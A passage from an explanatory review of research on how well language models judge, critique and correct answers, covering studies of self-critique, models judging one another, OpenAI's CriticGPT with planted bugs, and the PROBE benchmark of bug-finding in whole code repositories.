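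Correcting answers was harder than either of the other skills. Most models made the answers less accurate overall, and only Mixtral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 raised accuracy above the original 48.4%. In one variant, the models corrected only the answers that were wrong, so they could not ruin correct ones. GPT-3.5 then reached 61.2%, still slightly below the 62.7% it got by answering from scratch, which suggests that the wrong answer misled it. Models were better at correcting code, where the logic is the hard part, than algorithmic tasks that require attention to detail.

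Larger models were more consistent. The questions they answered correctly overlapped more with those whose answers they judged and corrected properly. Stronger models were generally better at judging weaker ones. However, some weaker models judged their own answers better than stronger models judged theirs, possibly because weak models' mistakes are easier to spot.

### Fifteen models judging one another

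Zhou and colleagues tested that idea by varying both the judge and the model it judged. They took 14 open models and GPT-4o, and had each one judge answers from all 15. From 12 benchmarks, they used 2,347 maths problems, ranging from grade school to olympiad level, 1,196 college-level multiple-choice questions, and 901 problems that require reasoning in ordinary language. Every model attempted each problem 64 times, and the team measured how easy a problem was by the share of successful attempts, averaged over the models. Each judge saw eight of each model's answers to a problem, four correct and four incorrect where possible. If a judge failed to reach a verdict, for instance because it ran out of space, the team counted the result as half an acceptance and half a rejection.

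The acceptance rate for correct answers rose steadily as problems became easier, in all three subjects and for every family of models. The error detection rate showed no clear trend. Zhou and colleagues attribute the difference to judges often solving the problem themselves and comparing answers, so when the problem is hard they get it wrong and reject a correct answer. In one maths problem, Alice and Bob each have a bag with the same five colours of ball. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, and Bob then moves a random ball back. Bob chooses from six balls, two of which are the same colour, and the bags match if he picks either of those two, so the probability is 1/3. GPT-4o decided that only one particular ball would do, which would make the probability 1/6, but it answered 1/5 and rejected another model's correct answer.

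To see how often this happens, the team had a second model read GPT-4o's explanations. On hard problems, 39.1% of GPT-4o's wrongful rejections contained a mistake in its own solution, so most had some other cause. Some rejections may come from a different reading of the question. In one logic puzzle, the premise is that platypuses are mammals, and the question is whether it follows that they are reptiles. The official answer is "uncertain", because nothing in the puzzle rules out a mammal being a reptile. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B, answered "no", as many people would.

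The strength of the generator had the opposite effect. Judges accepted most correct answers whichever model wrote them, but they caught a much smaller share of the errors made by strong models. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B and only 17% of those by Qwen3-32B. Even if it had accepted every correct answer by Qwen3-32B, its balanced accuracy would have been at most 59%. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison only on problems that every model had got wrong at least once, so the strong models' errors did not simply come from harder problems.

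Weak models make mistakes that are easy to spot. Asked for the probability that two randomly chosen primes from the first six have an even sum, Llama-3.1-8B correctly noted that 2 plus an odd prime is odd, but then counted that case as even and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge only had to notice the contradiction. Strong models more often miss a case early and then reason consistently to a wrong answer. The team had a model search the wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic errors and missing conclusions. These flaws were less common in wrong answers from stronger generators.

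Mistakes in the benchmarks could explain part of the decline. If the official answer to a problem is wrong, a strong model is more likely to give the true answer, and a judge that accepts it is scored as missing an error. Zhou and colleagues checked whether answers marked as wrong were equivalent to the official ones, but this does not correct wrong official answers. Such mistakes seem unlikely to explain a drop as large as the one from 68% to 17%. A decline that steep could keep a model's self-critique score flat even as the model becomes a better critic.

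In the appendices, Zhou and colleagues also tested Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B as reasoning models. Like the other judges, both accepted more correct answers on easier problems, but they also caught more errors there. They still caught fewer errors by strong generators, although the decline was milder. In maths, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model showed the same two trends as the smaller judges. So did Qwen2.5-72B with two other prompts, one of which told it to solve the problem before judging.

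### Does a judge need to be able to solve the problem?

Averaged over all problems, models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging answers, and the relationship was nearly linear. This agrees with Lin and colleagues' findings. The relationship changed when Zhou and colleagues separated the maths problems by difficulty, as these approximate figures from their appendix show.

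| Share of attempts that succeed, averaged over models | Judges compared | How often each solves the problems | Balanced accuracy as a judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard: 0.2–0.3 | Qwen2.5-72B and Qwen3-32B | 0.4 and 0.6 | Both about 0.7 |
| Medium: 0.4–0.5 | Another model and Qwen3-32B | 0.5 and 0.8 | 0.70 and 0.75 |
| Easy: 0.9–1.0 | Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-32B | Both near 1.0 | About 0.1 apart |

On medium problems, judging accuracy rose steadily with solving ability. On easy problems, solving ability still distinguished the weaker judges, but it no longer predicted judging accuracy among models that solved nearly everything. Zhou and colleagues attribute the remaining differences to the ability to notice subtle mistakes that strong models make, which a model can lack even if it can solve the problem itself.

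The models' ability to judge answers levelled off on hard problems. Zhou and colleagues interpret this to mean that a model must solve such problems much more often than any of theirs did before it can judge answers reliably. That is plausible, but none of the 15 models was above this proposed threshold, so the study could not test whether judging improves beyond it.

Qwen3-32B solved about 80% of medium problems (*p* ≈ 0.8), so *q*, its chance of making any one particular mistake, was at most 0.2. The formula for a judge that solves each problem once and compares answers then gives a balanced accuracy of at least 80%, and closer to 90% if wrong answers rarely coincide. Qwen3-32B actually scored about 75% as a judge. These are rounded figures for one model, but they suggest that it judged less accurately than it could have by re-solving the problems. It may have put less effort into judging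 than into solving, or trusted the given answer too much.

A judge that re-solves the problem can also do worse than chance. Some of the reasoning problems have only three possible answers. A judge that always gets such a problem wrong rejects every correct answer. It also accepts about half of the wrong answers, because they match its own, so its balanced accuracy is about 25%. Zhou and colleagues found scores below 50% on the hardest reasoning problems, though not in maths, where wrong answers seldom match by accident.

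### Using a judge to filter answers

These results matter for a common way of improving a model's output, which is to draw many answers and discard those that a judge rejects. If a share *g* of the answers is correct, the judge accepts correct answers at a rate of *a*, and its error detection rate is *d*, then

accuracy of the remaining answers = *ga* / (*ga* + (1 − *g*)(1 − *d*)).

Suppose a weak generator is right 60% of the time, and a judge accepts 90% of its correct answers and catches 70% of its errors. Out of every 100 answers, the judge accepts 54 correct and 12 wrong ones, so 82% of the accepted answers are correct. Suppose a strong generator is right 80% of the time, but the judge catches only 30% of its errors. Even if the judge accepts 95% of its correct answers, only 84% of the accepted answers are correct, and the 20-point gap between the generators shrinks to less than 3 points.

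Zhou and colleagues found the same effect with two of Google's Gemma2 models, using GPT-4o as the judge. The 27-billion-parameter model started 10.3 points ahead of the 9-billion-parameter one, and filtering cut its lead to 2.5 points, closing 75.7% of the gap. This was a favourable case, based on 181 fairly easy maths problems. Over whole subjects, filtering mostly closed 30–50% of the gap between a weaker and a stronger model.

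A strong judge was not always worth its cost. GPT-4o improved results only a little, and hardly more than Qwen2.5-7B did, on very easy problems, very hard problems, and answers by strong generators. On the same 181 problems, GPT-4o got 95.2% right when it answered them itself, while Qwen3-4B got 93.8% right alone and 95.4% with GPT-4o as its judge. GPT-4o used 193 tokens (word fragments) per prompt to judge and 482 to answer, so the main benefit of using it as a judge was lower cost.

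Models can also filter their own answers. When a model was unsure about a question, Luo and colleagues had it discard the answers it judged wrong before taking a majority vote among its 64 attempts. Accuracy on GSM8K rose from 91.3% to 92.7% for PaLM-2, from 95.8% to 96.2% for GPT-4, and from 83.5% to 84.0% for ChatGPT. The test has 1,319 problems, so the gains amount to about 5 to 18 extra correct answers.

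Comparing answers side by side seems to work better than judging them one at a time. In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) had models rate their own solutions to programming and maths problems from 1 to 10, either one at a time or in pairs. Models rating one solution at a time often gave high scores to plausible but wrong ones. Rating them in pairs, in a tournament that matched solutions with similar scores, improved the accuracy of the final choice by up to 10%. OpenAI's 2022 study also measured discrimination by having models choose between two answers. A model may therefore be able to tell which of two answers is better but still accept too many wrong answers as correct.

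### How a weak model agreed with a strong one on 95% of critiques

*Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* reports a result that seems to contradict the pattern so far, in which models that solve problems better are mostly also better at judging answers. Eight models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.2, wrote questions in 44 areas of mathematics, answered each other's questions and criticised the answers. The researchers then used a stronger model, GPT-5.4 at high reasoning effort, as the reference. It marked only 15.7% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers as correct, but agreed with GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdict on 95.3% of critiques. Across all eight models, the share of correct answers ranged from 16% to 99%, while agreement on critiques was between 88% and 96%. The researchers conclude that catching errors is substantially easier than avoiding them.

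The two percentages are not comparable, because a verdict has only two options and one was nearly always right. In the main experiment, panels of models unanimously upheld 566 claims that an answer was wrong, rejected 10, and passed 44 to people. A judge that upheld every claim without reading it would have matched the final decision at least 91% of the time.

The F1 scores in the same results show a similar imbalance. If two judges agree on a share *A* of cases, always on the positive verdict, then F1 equals 2*A*/(1 + *A*). For GPT-3.5 Turbo, which agreed with GPT-5.4 on 95.3% of cases, this gives 0.976, matching the reported figure. The other seven models fit to within about 0.001. So the models and GPT-5.4 almost never agreed on a negative verdict, and a judge that always gave the positive one would have agreed with GPT-5.4 at least as often as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. The 95.3% agreement is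 therefore not evidence that GPT-3.5 Turbo can tell a sound critique from an unsound one, or find an error that nobody has pointed out.

One published case shows that GPT-3.5 Turbo's verdicts may be unreliable. A critic correctly objected that an answer had confused two ways of measuring an operator's size, and the answer's author admitted the mistake. Five other judges upheld the objection. GPT-3.5 Turbo voted for the author, even though it wrote in its explanation that the critique was valid.

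The paper has better evidence on missed errors, which comes from answers that contradict each other. Among 3,779 pairs of answers to the same question, where no critic had refuted either answer, GPT-5.4 found 160 pairs (4.2%) that were contradictory. At least one answer in each of these pairs must be wrong, so the critics had missed an error. The rate was 14.5–18.3% for pairs that included an answer by GPT-3.5 Turbo, but at most 0.4% for pairs from the four strongest models. These rates give only a lower limit on missed errors, because two answers with the same mistake do not contradict each other, and Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that strong models' mistakes are the hardest to catch.

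### Facts that models recognise but cannot recall

On factual questions, there is stronger evidence that judging can be easier than answering. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on 150 invented facts, for example that a substance called Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease. Because the facts were made up, the team knew exactly what each model had read about them. After each round of training, they tested whether the model could name the cure, confirm the right one and reject a wrong one.

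The models learned to judge whether an answer was right before they could produce the right answer themselves. The gap usually closed with more training, though not for Phi-4 Mini, one of the smallest models. After further training on unrelated facts, the models' ability to produce the answers collapsed, while their ability to judge them declined slowly and then levelled off at a higher point.

The team then tested GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 on real facts that the web covers to different degrees: closing values of the S&P 500 share index, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024. For basketball games from around 2013, GPT 5.4 gave the right score 50% of the time. When judging scores it was shown, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones.

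Here too, a verdict is easier to guess than a score, so the comparison needs a correction. If GPT 5.4 had judged only by recalling each score and comparing it with the one given, it would have accepted about 50% of the true scores. It accepted 80% (with a margin of error of about 6 points), so it recognised many scores that it could not recall. If two people used GPT 5.4 to settle an argument in which one had the right score and the other a wrong one, it would accept only the right score in 70% of cases and only the wrong one in 2.4%. In the rest, it would accept both or neither.

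More reasoning did not close the gap, and it made the OpenAI models more likely to accept both true and false statements. Smaller versions of the models had wider gaps, and their ability to reject false statements fell more than their ability to accept true ones. The smallest, GPT 5.4 Nano, declined most requests to recall the less widely covered facts, but it still judged statements about them true or false.

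Models judged answers poorly when a fact had changed. Davidson and colleagues retrained their open models on sentences that replaced an old answer with a new one. The models then produced the new answer, but when asked to judge, they accepted both the old and the new. The retraining sentences did not mark the old answer as wrong. GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 made a similar mistake with the weekly US singles chart. When a claim put the wrong song at a chart position, they were less likely to reject it if that song had held the position a week earlier or later than if the song was picked at random from the top ten.

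These results fit Luo and colleagues' explanation of why self-critique failed on TruthfulQA. Checking helps when a model has learned a fact too weakly to recall it, because it can often still recognise the fact. But if the model has learned something false or out of date, it recognises that too, so checking its answer against the same memory tends to confirm the error.

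## Planted bugs in short programs: CriticGPT

In June 2024, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI scored critiques instead of verdicts by checking whether each critique described a bug that a person had planted. Their critic, CriticGPT, was from the GPT-4 family, so its scores are now out of date, but later researchers have kept using planted flaws.

The programs were short pieces of Python, mostly from the conversations that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. CriticGPT usually quoted several parts of a program and commented on each. In one task, ChatGPT had to write a function that opens a file only if it is inside a folder called "/safedir". Its program checked whether the file's path started with "/safedir", and CriticGPT pointed out that files in a similarly named folder, such as "/safedir2", would also pass. CriticGPT also objected that the program opened files only for reading, although the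 task never mentioned writing.

### How contractors planted and rated

After planting a bug and describing it, contractors had to verify that an existing critic missed it in at least one of three tries. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but the bugs became noticeably subtler. The team replaced the critic twice over several months, so contractors tested many of the bugs against ChatGPT and many against an early CriticGPT.

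The same contractor then ranked three model critiques and a "gold" critique made from their own bug descriptions. McAleese and colleagues used these rankings to train a reward model, which predicts how highly a person would rate a critique. They then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that the reward model scored well. Critics trained only on unaltered programs did much worse on both planted and natural bugs, though GPT-4 graded that comparison. McAleese and colleagues suspect that without a known bug to look for, contractors disagreed too much for the reward model to learn from their rankings.

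Raters in the evaluation never scored their own critiques. They saw four critiques of one program side by side, along with a description of the known bug, and did not know who or what had written each critique. They gave each critique separate scores for catching that bug, thoroughness, false alarms and overall quality. The team compared scores only between critiques of the same program, because people rate more consistently within a comparison than across different programs.

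They summarised the comparisons as Elo scores, the system that ranks chess players. If critics A and B have scores *R*<sub>A</sub> and *R*<sub>B</sub>, the estimated chance that a rater prefers A's critique is

P(A preferred) = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400)).

A tie counts as half a win for each side. A lead of about 92 points for critic A over critic B means raters prefer A 63% of the time, and a lead of about 241 points means they prefer it 80% of the time. The formula puts every critic on a single scale, which assumes that point leads can be added together. If raters prefer A to B 63% of the time and B to C 63% of the time, the formula implies that they prefer A to C 74% of the time. Real preferences may not work this way if, for example, raters value one critic for its thoroughness and another for its brevity.

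### CriticGPT against paid reviewers

Raters preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 62.8% of the time on natural bugs, which contractors had already pointed out in ChatGPT's answers during their normal work. The paper gives a 69% confidence interval of 60.5–65.1%, and a conventional 95% interval would be about 58–67%. On planted bugs, raters preferred model critiques more than 80% of the time. OpenAI's announcement of the study, *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), also reports 63% for natural bugs, but that figure is the preference for CriticGPT over ChatGPT, not over humans.

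ChatGPT and CriticGPT both caught many more planted bugs than the contractors did. The contractors had a median of five years' Python experience, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, and could run the code and look things up. McAleese and colleagues think the contractors did worse mainly because they made fewer comments, and then because some Python libraries were unfamiliar and the bugs were difficult. They add that some people could surely beat the models. Making more comments raises recall, so part of the models' lead came from commenting more.

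The critiques did not clearly help people choose between programs. In a separate experiment, contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-contest problem and had 20 minutes to pick the one that passed its tests, without running the code. Critiques from an early GPT-4-sized critic made no significant difference. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the problem was a difference in computation, because they had drawn many solutions to find pairs that people struggled to tell apart, while the critic had one attempt at each solution. Saunders and colleagues had likewise found that critiques helped people find flaws without clearly helping them choose the better summary.

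The team also trained classifiers to tell whether someone had altered a program. Small classifiers did poorly, and larger ones did steadily better. In the 10% of cases where the largest classifier was most confidently wrong, critics still caught the planted bug about 54% of the time. So a model that misses a bug as a classifier may still describe it as a critic. Such cases made McAleese and colleagues doubt that training a classifier reveals all the information a model contains, and they did not try to measure the discriminator-critique gap.

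### What the 30-fold estimate assumes

Larger models missed fewer planted bugs. Models with CriticGPT's training also missed fewer than versions of ChatGPT of the same size. The team estimated that ChatGPT would need about 30 times as much pre-training computation to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT did without its search procedure. They call this estimate a naive extrapolation because it extends ChatGPT's trend beyond the models they tested.

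The 30-fold estimate depends heavily on the slope of that trend. It assumes that every tenfold increase in computation cuts the miss rate by the same number of points, and a 30-fold increase amounts to about one and a half tenfold increases. If each tenfold increase beyond the tested range brought only half the expected gain, ChatGPT would need about three of them, or 900 times as much computation. If each brought twice the expected gain, it would need only about 5.5 times as much. The estimate also assumes that the larger ChatGPT would be trained with no new data or other changes.

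More importantly, the estimate covers only planted bugs, which resemble CriticGPT's training data. On natural bugs, CriticGPT without search could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT, so the same calculation might not show that critique training can replace any increase in model size. This was partly because CriticGPT made fewer and more reliable claims, and partly because the production ChatGPT had much more training. Compared with a version of ChatGPT that had a similar amount of training, CriticGPT had higher precision and recall on natural bugs. The study is good evidence that training in critique helps, but not that it is generally equivalent to a 30-fold increase in model size.

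### Catching more bugs and inventing more

Critics that invented more bugs also tended to catch more real ones. The models invented bugs and nitpicked much more often than people did, although CriticGPT did so less than ChatGPT. To control this trade-off, the team used a search procedure that builds up a critique one comment at a time:

1. Force the critic to start quoting a part of the program, and draw four continuations.
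2. Score them with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Force each of those to start another quotation, and again draw four continuations.
4. Stop after four rounds, which produce 28 candidate critiques, and choose the one with the highest value of

reward-model score + length bonus × number of quoted passages.

Suppose a critique with two comments scores 1.0 and one with five comments scores 0.4. With a bonus of 0.1 per comment, the short critique ranks higher, at 1.2 to 0.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one ranks higher, at 1.9 to 1.6. The team tried four settings, which gave CriticGPT averages of two, three, four and five comments, and most of the reported results use the four-comment setting. Raising the bonus made critiques more comprehensive but added false claims. The same search also made ChatGPT's critiques more comprehensive, but they never became as precise as CriticGPT's.

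Contractors working with CriticGPT balanced comprehensiveness against false alarms better than the models alone did at any setting. They started from CriticGPT's comments and often deleted some, but less often added their own. Their critiques were about as comprehensive as CriticGPT's and contained fewer invented bugs and nitpicks, though still more than those of people working alone. Raters preferred the teams' critiques to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time, which is no better than the 62.8% for CriticGPT alone.

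McAleese and colleagues did not know which balance would be best for training ChatGPT, because testing this would have required collecting a separate set of training data at each setting, which was too expensive. Trębacz, who also worked on CriticGPT, and colleagues later wrote that CriticGPT was designed for simpler tasks and was not suitable for deployment. They put precision ahead of recall in OpenAI's newer code reviewer because programmers stop using a noisy tool.

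### How planted bugs bias the test

The planted bugs were harder to find than the natural ones partly because a contractor had already caught every natural one. Neither set includes mistakes the model made that nobody noticed.

Planted bugs make it easier for raters to agree. Raters agreed much more on whether a critique mentioned a specified bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. They often disagreed about which of two critiques of an ordinary low-rated answer was better, but agreed more when the answer had a planted bug with a description. But a critic can also learn what kinds of bug people tend to plant. Compared with ChatGPT, CriticGPT without search did better on planted bugs than on natural ones, because it had learned not to mention many types of error that were rare among the planted bugs.

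Choosing bugs that an existing critic sometimes misses adds another bias. If a critic catches a bug with probability *p* on each try, it misses the bug at least once in three tries with probability 1 − *p*³. Suppose the critic catches half of all proposed bugs 90% of the time and the other half 30% of the time, so its average recall is 60%. Keeping only the bugs it misses at least once in three tries retains 27% of the first group and 97% of the second, which lowers its recall to 43%. A different critic that catches 60% of both groups would still score 60%.

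The rule therefore makes the test harder for the critic that contractors plant bugs against, and for similar critics. Bugs selected against ChatGPT make CriticGPT look better by comparison and inflate the 30-fold estimate. Bugs selected against an early CriticGPT probably have the opposite effect, and it is hard to tell which effect is larger. The comparison with people is easier to interpret because nobody removed bugs that people found easy. If anything, the selection makes the models' lead over the contractors look smaller than it is.

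### When models plant the flaws

McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could plant bugs in future, which might make the bugs more like models' natural mistakes. Later researchers found that models often plant bugs that are too simple. *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025) found that a model simply told to insert bugs made superficial one-line changes. *Diff-Based Code Corruption using LLMs for Large-Scale Bugfix Benchmarking* (2026) describes bugs that GPT-4 had written for an earlier test set, some of which were easy to spot, for example because they contained the word "bug". In *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026), one model both planted and repaired bugs, and when the bugs only had to make tests fail, they became less realistic. The researchers remedied this by tying the bugs to a set of reference bugs.

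Training a critic on poor planted flaws can make it worse. Tang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Evolving Critique Abilities in Large Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-72B to criticise mathematical solutions and scored it by whether it wrote a correct solution after its critique. It scored 53.0% before training and 49.0% after training on 170,000 examples in which a model had planted the errors. These errors were repetitive, and most were basic arithmetic slips or mixed-up variables. The model scored 58.3% when it instead learned from critiques of models' natural errors, written with a correct solution for comparison. With this method, larger models also scored higher, from 41.7% at 1.5 billion parameters to 51.2% at 7 billion and 58.3% at 72 billion.

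Models trained on realistic planted errors may still miss natural ones. In *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) planted errors in worked solutions to multiplication problems and small Sudoku puzzles. They trained three models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters to announce each error and correct it. In multiplication, the planting method could reproduce at least 95% of the models' natural errors exactly. The models still recognised natural errors less often than planted ones. Qwen2.5 recognised 94% of planted errors but only 8% of natural ones in Sudoku, and Gemma 3 recognised 83% of planted errors but only 20% of natural ones in multiplication. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model's natural errors depend on the context in which it makes them, which random planting does not imitate. The study tested very small models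 on their own kind of mistake, so the drop could be smaller for a large model that criticises someone else's work.

In *HalluPeer* (2026), training on planted errors transferred better to natural ones. A Qwen3-32B detector, trained only on false claims that a model had planted in peer reviews of scientific papers, caught all 20 natural false claims in a set of 1,161 reviews, but its false-positive rate was 22.1%. If each false claim was in a different review, the detector raised about 250 false alarms, and only about 7% of its warnings were correct.

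### Errors in answers rated "flawless"

The evidence that CriticGPT could find flaws outside code comes from ChatGPT training data, mostly for tasks that did not involve code, that a first contractor had rated "flawless". The team ran CriticGPT on many of these answers and, where it reported a problem, had people review the answer with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer decided the critique had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly poor ratings only 6% of the time.

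The 24% applies only to answers that CriticGPT had objected to, while the 6% applies to "flawless" answers in general. If CriticGPT objected to a share *f* of all the answers, the confirmed problems amount to 24% × *f* of the total.

| Share of answers that CriticGPT objects to | Confirmed problems, as a share of all answers |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.4% |
| 25% | 6% |
| 50% | 12% |
| 100% | 24% |

The paper does not report this share. If it was 25%, reviewers with critiques found problems in 6% of all the answers, the same proportion as reviewers without critiques. CriticGPT would still have been useful, because people would have had to review only a quarter of the answers to find that many flawed ones. But the figures do not show that critiques make people four times as likely to notice a flaw. SiliconANGLE (2024) went even further, reporting that CriticGPT found errors in 24% of the data marked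 "flawless".

A critique can also persuade a reviewer that a minor or invented problem is serious, and there was no planted flaw here to check against. A fairer test would give two groups of people the same answers, all of which CriticGPT had objected to, and show the critiques to only one group. It would still need to separate the results for code from the rest, since some of the confirmed problems may have been in code.

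### Critics trained in one subject and tested in another

Later studies test transfer more directly. Tang and colleagues trained one critic on mathematics and another on science, then tested both in each subject on an even mix of right and wrong solutions. The table shows how often the critic ended with a correct solution. The first two rows are averages calculated from the individual test scores, because the paper's own average for the maths-trained critic in maths, 64.5%, does not match those scores.

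| Critic | Mathematics (five tests) | Science (three tests) |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60.6% | 52.8% |
| Trained on mathematics | 62.5% | 61.4% |
| Trained on science | 61.8% | 67.4% |

The maths-trained critic seems to have improved more in science than in maths, but nearly all of the gain in science came from one test, MMLU-STEM, where its score rose from 42.1% to 64.7%. It gained 4.9 points on another science test, ARC-C, and lost 1.6 points on GPQA, which has graduate-level questions. The jump on MMLU-STEM might have a narrow cause, such as learning to handle that test's format, so the evidence for transfer to science in general is weaker than the average suggests.

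Other studies measure whether a critic helps an agent, a model that carries out a task in many steps. In *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026) trained critics with 4 billion parameters on questions that require combining several facts, rewarding them when the agent succeeded after reading their advice. They then tested the critics with two agents on web research and on customer service for a shop and an airline. A critic trained with Wikipedia search raised both agents' average success rates in all three areas, by 1.0 to 7.8 points. Another, trained on questions that came with a fixed set of passages, raised the rate in five of the six cases and lowered it from 48.8% to 44.5% in the sixth. Each test had only 20 to 64 tasks, so that loss and several of the gains could be due to chance.

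When Kimi K3, a much stronger model without this training, acted as the critic, it lowered the agent's success rate in four of the six cases. General ability therefore doesn't guarantee useful advice. But Polezhaev and colleagues' critics also suggest what to do next, so an agent can benefit even if the critic has found no flaw.

Gains outside the training subject are often modest. In *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026), a critic trained only on Python helped each of two agents complete six more of 300 tasks in nine other programming languages, a gain of 2.0 points. *Critique-RL* (Xi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports an improvement of 9.02% on tasks like those in training and 5.70% on others. *Critique-Coder* (2025) found that a model trained partly on criticising code got better at solving logic puzzles, but this doesn't show that it got better at criticising solutions to them.

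### Current models on planted bugs

OpenAI did not release CriticGPT's test data, so outsiders cannot run newer models on the same bugs. No published study appears to have tested the leading models of late 2026 on bugs that people planted this way.

The closest recent figures come from the security company Snyk. *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026) tested Claude models up to Opus 4.7 on ten JavaScript projects, most of them small, with 44 known security flaws. The highest recall was 81%, but 41% of that model's reports did not match any flaw on the list. Some of those reports may describe real flaws, because the list consists of what Snyk's own scanning tool found. It is also unclear whether anyone planted the flaws.

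The models' reports also varied from run to run. Nearly half of the flaws that only the models reported appeared in just one of five identical scans. In the largest project, the best model's F1 score was 40%, compared with 75.4% for the best model across all ten projects. High scores on small programs may therefore not carry over to whole repositories like those Paina and colleagues used.

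## Real bugs in whole code repositories: PROBE and code-review tests

The programs in the CriticGPT study were short, and contractors had either planted the bugs or already caught them. In October 2026, Paina and colleagues published *PROBE*, a test in which models report every bug they can find in a whole repository. A repository holds all of a project's code and the history of changes to it. PROBE uses 20 repositories, which range from about 2,000 to 123,000 lines of code.

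### How 18 months of fixes became a reference set

The reference set consists of bugs that the projects' maintainers, the people who look after them, went on to fix. To build it, Paina and colleagues searched the 13,254 commits, or recorded changes, made between 1 January 2025 and 1 July 2026:

1. Simple rules and a language model picked out 4,296 commits that corrected the program's behaviour.
2. A model split these into 4,763 candidate bugs, because one commit can fix several.
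3. The team traced the repaired lines back to the version of 1 January 2025 and dropped bugs in code that did not exist there, which left 3,345.
4. An agent with access to the project's history checked whether each bug was already present, which left 2,501.
5. Merging duplicates left 2,457.

Two projects, an SQL parser and a workflow tool, supply 38% of the bugs, while two others supply three each. Average recall was about 3% on the SQL parser and over 40% on two smaller projects, so the overall scores depend partly on which projects the team chose.

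The list also contains mistakes. The team checked 100 of the bugs by hand and rejected 12. An agent reviewed all 2,457 and rejected 209 (8.5%), for reasons such as a description that contradicts the code. In the hand-checked sample, the agent rejected 17 bugs, but only six of them were among the team's 12. Because the team and the agent agreed on so few of the rejections, Paina and colleagues kept the whole set. These mistakes lower recall only slightly. Even if 12% of the list is wrong and no model matched any of those bugs, removing them would raise the best recall only from 20.8% to 23.6%.

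To score a model, a program compares each of the model's findings with every reference bug in the same project and discards pairs that have little in common. Gemini 3.5 Flash then decides whether each remaining pair shares a root cause. In a trial with 67 expert-confirmed matches, Gemini found 65 or 66 in each run and added at most one doubtful match. Matching errors are therefore too rare to explain the low scores.

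### More findings at the same precision

Given a simple instruction to audit a whole repository, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Luna each reported fewer than 100 bugs across all 20 projects and found less than 1% of the bugs in the reference set. The team therefore split the work into 740 sessions, each covering a group of files but with access to the rest of the project. This raised both models' recall to nearly 8%, but precision fell from 17% to 6% for Sonnet 5 and from 32% to 7% for Luna.

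The table shows results with the split sessions. The last column comes from a separate check of whether the findings in a sample from each model were real bugs.

| Model | Reasoning effort | Findings | Recall | Precision | Valid findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Low | 2,027 | 5.3% | 6.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Medium | 2,774 | 7.6% | 7.0% | 89% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Very high | 6,636 | 17.3% | 7.1% | – |
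| GPT-5.6 Terra | Medium | 3,093 | 9.1% | 7.6% | 93% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Low | 3,903 | 11.4% | 7.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Medium | 6,675 | 16.9% | 6.7% | 95% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | 8,285 | 20.8% | 6.7% | – |
| GPT-5.4 | Medium | 4,204 | 11.0% | 6.9% | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | High | 5,019 | 15.2% | 8.1% | 94% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | High | 6,029 | 15.8% | 7.0% | 89% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Medium | 3,867 | 9.8% | 6.4% | 73% |
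| Muse Spark 1.3 | High | 8,372 | 15.9% | 4.8% | 71% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | Medium | 3,472 | 7.9% | 5.8% | 64% |

The tenth model, Claude Opus 5, audited only five of the projects, to limit the cost. It found 21.2% of the reference bugs in those five, while the smaller Sonnet 5 found 9.5%. Their precision was nearly the same, at 10.0% for Opus 5 and 9.7% for Sonnet 5.

A stronger model and more reasoning each raised recall but barely changed precision. The two can also substitute for each other. Luna at very high effort slightly beat Sol at medium effort on both recall and precision, and it cost $131, compared with $678 for Sol.

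Across the runs, recall and the number of findings have a correlation of 0.94. This follows almost automatically from the steady precision. If each matching finding corresponds to a different reference bug, then

recall = findings × precision / 2,457,

so with constant precision, a model that reports twice as many bugs has twice the recall.

Keeping precision steady while the number of findings triples is still an achievement. A model that only lowered its threshold for reporting bugs would probably add more false alarms than real bugs, as CriticGPT did when its search procedure favoured longer critiques. Extra reasoning seems to uncover more bugs while keeping the quality of the findings about the same. But maintainers still get the same proportion of useful reports. At 7% precision, only about one report in 14 matches a bug that someone later fixed.

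Repeating the search helps somewhat. On average, only 57% of the findings in one Luna run appeared in another run at the same setting. Findings that appeared in all ten Luna runs had a precision of 10.5%, higher than that of any single run of any model. Pooling five runs of Muse Spark raised its recall from 15.9% to 26.7%.

### Why valid findings count as errors

Most of the reports describe real bugs, despite the 7% precision. Paina and colleagues gave 100 findings from each of nine models to a panel of other models, which had to demonstrate each bug by triggering it with realistic input. Of the findings it reached a decision on, the panel confirmed 85% overall and 84% of those that matched nothing in the reference set.

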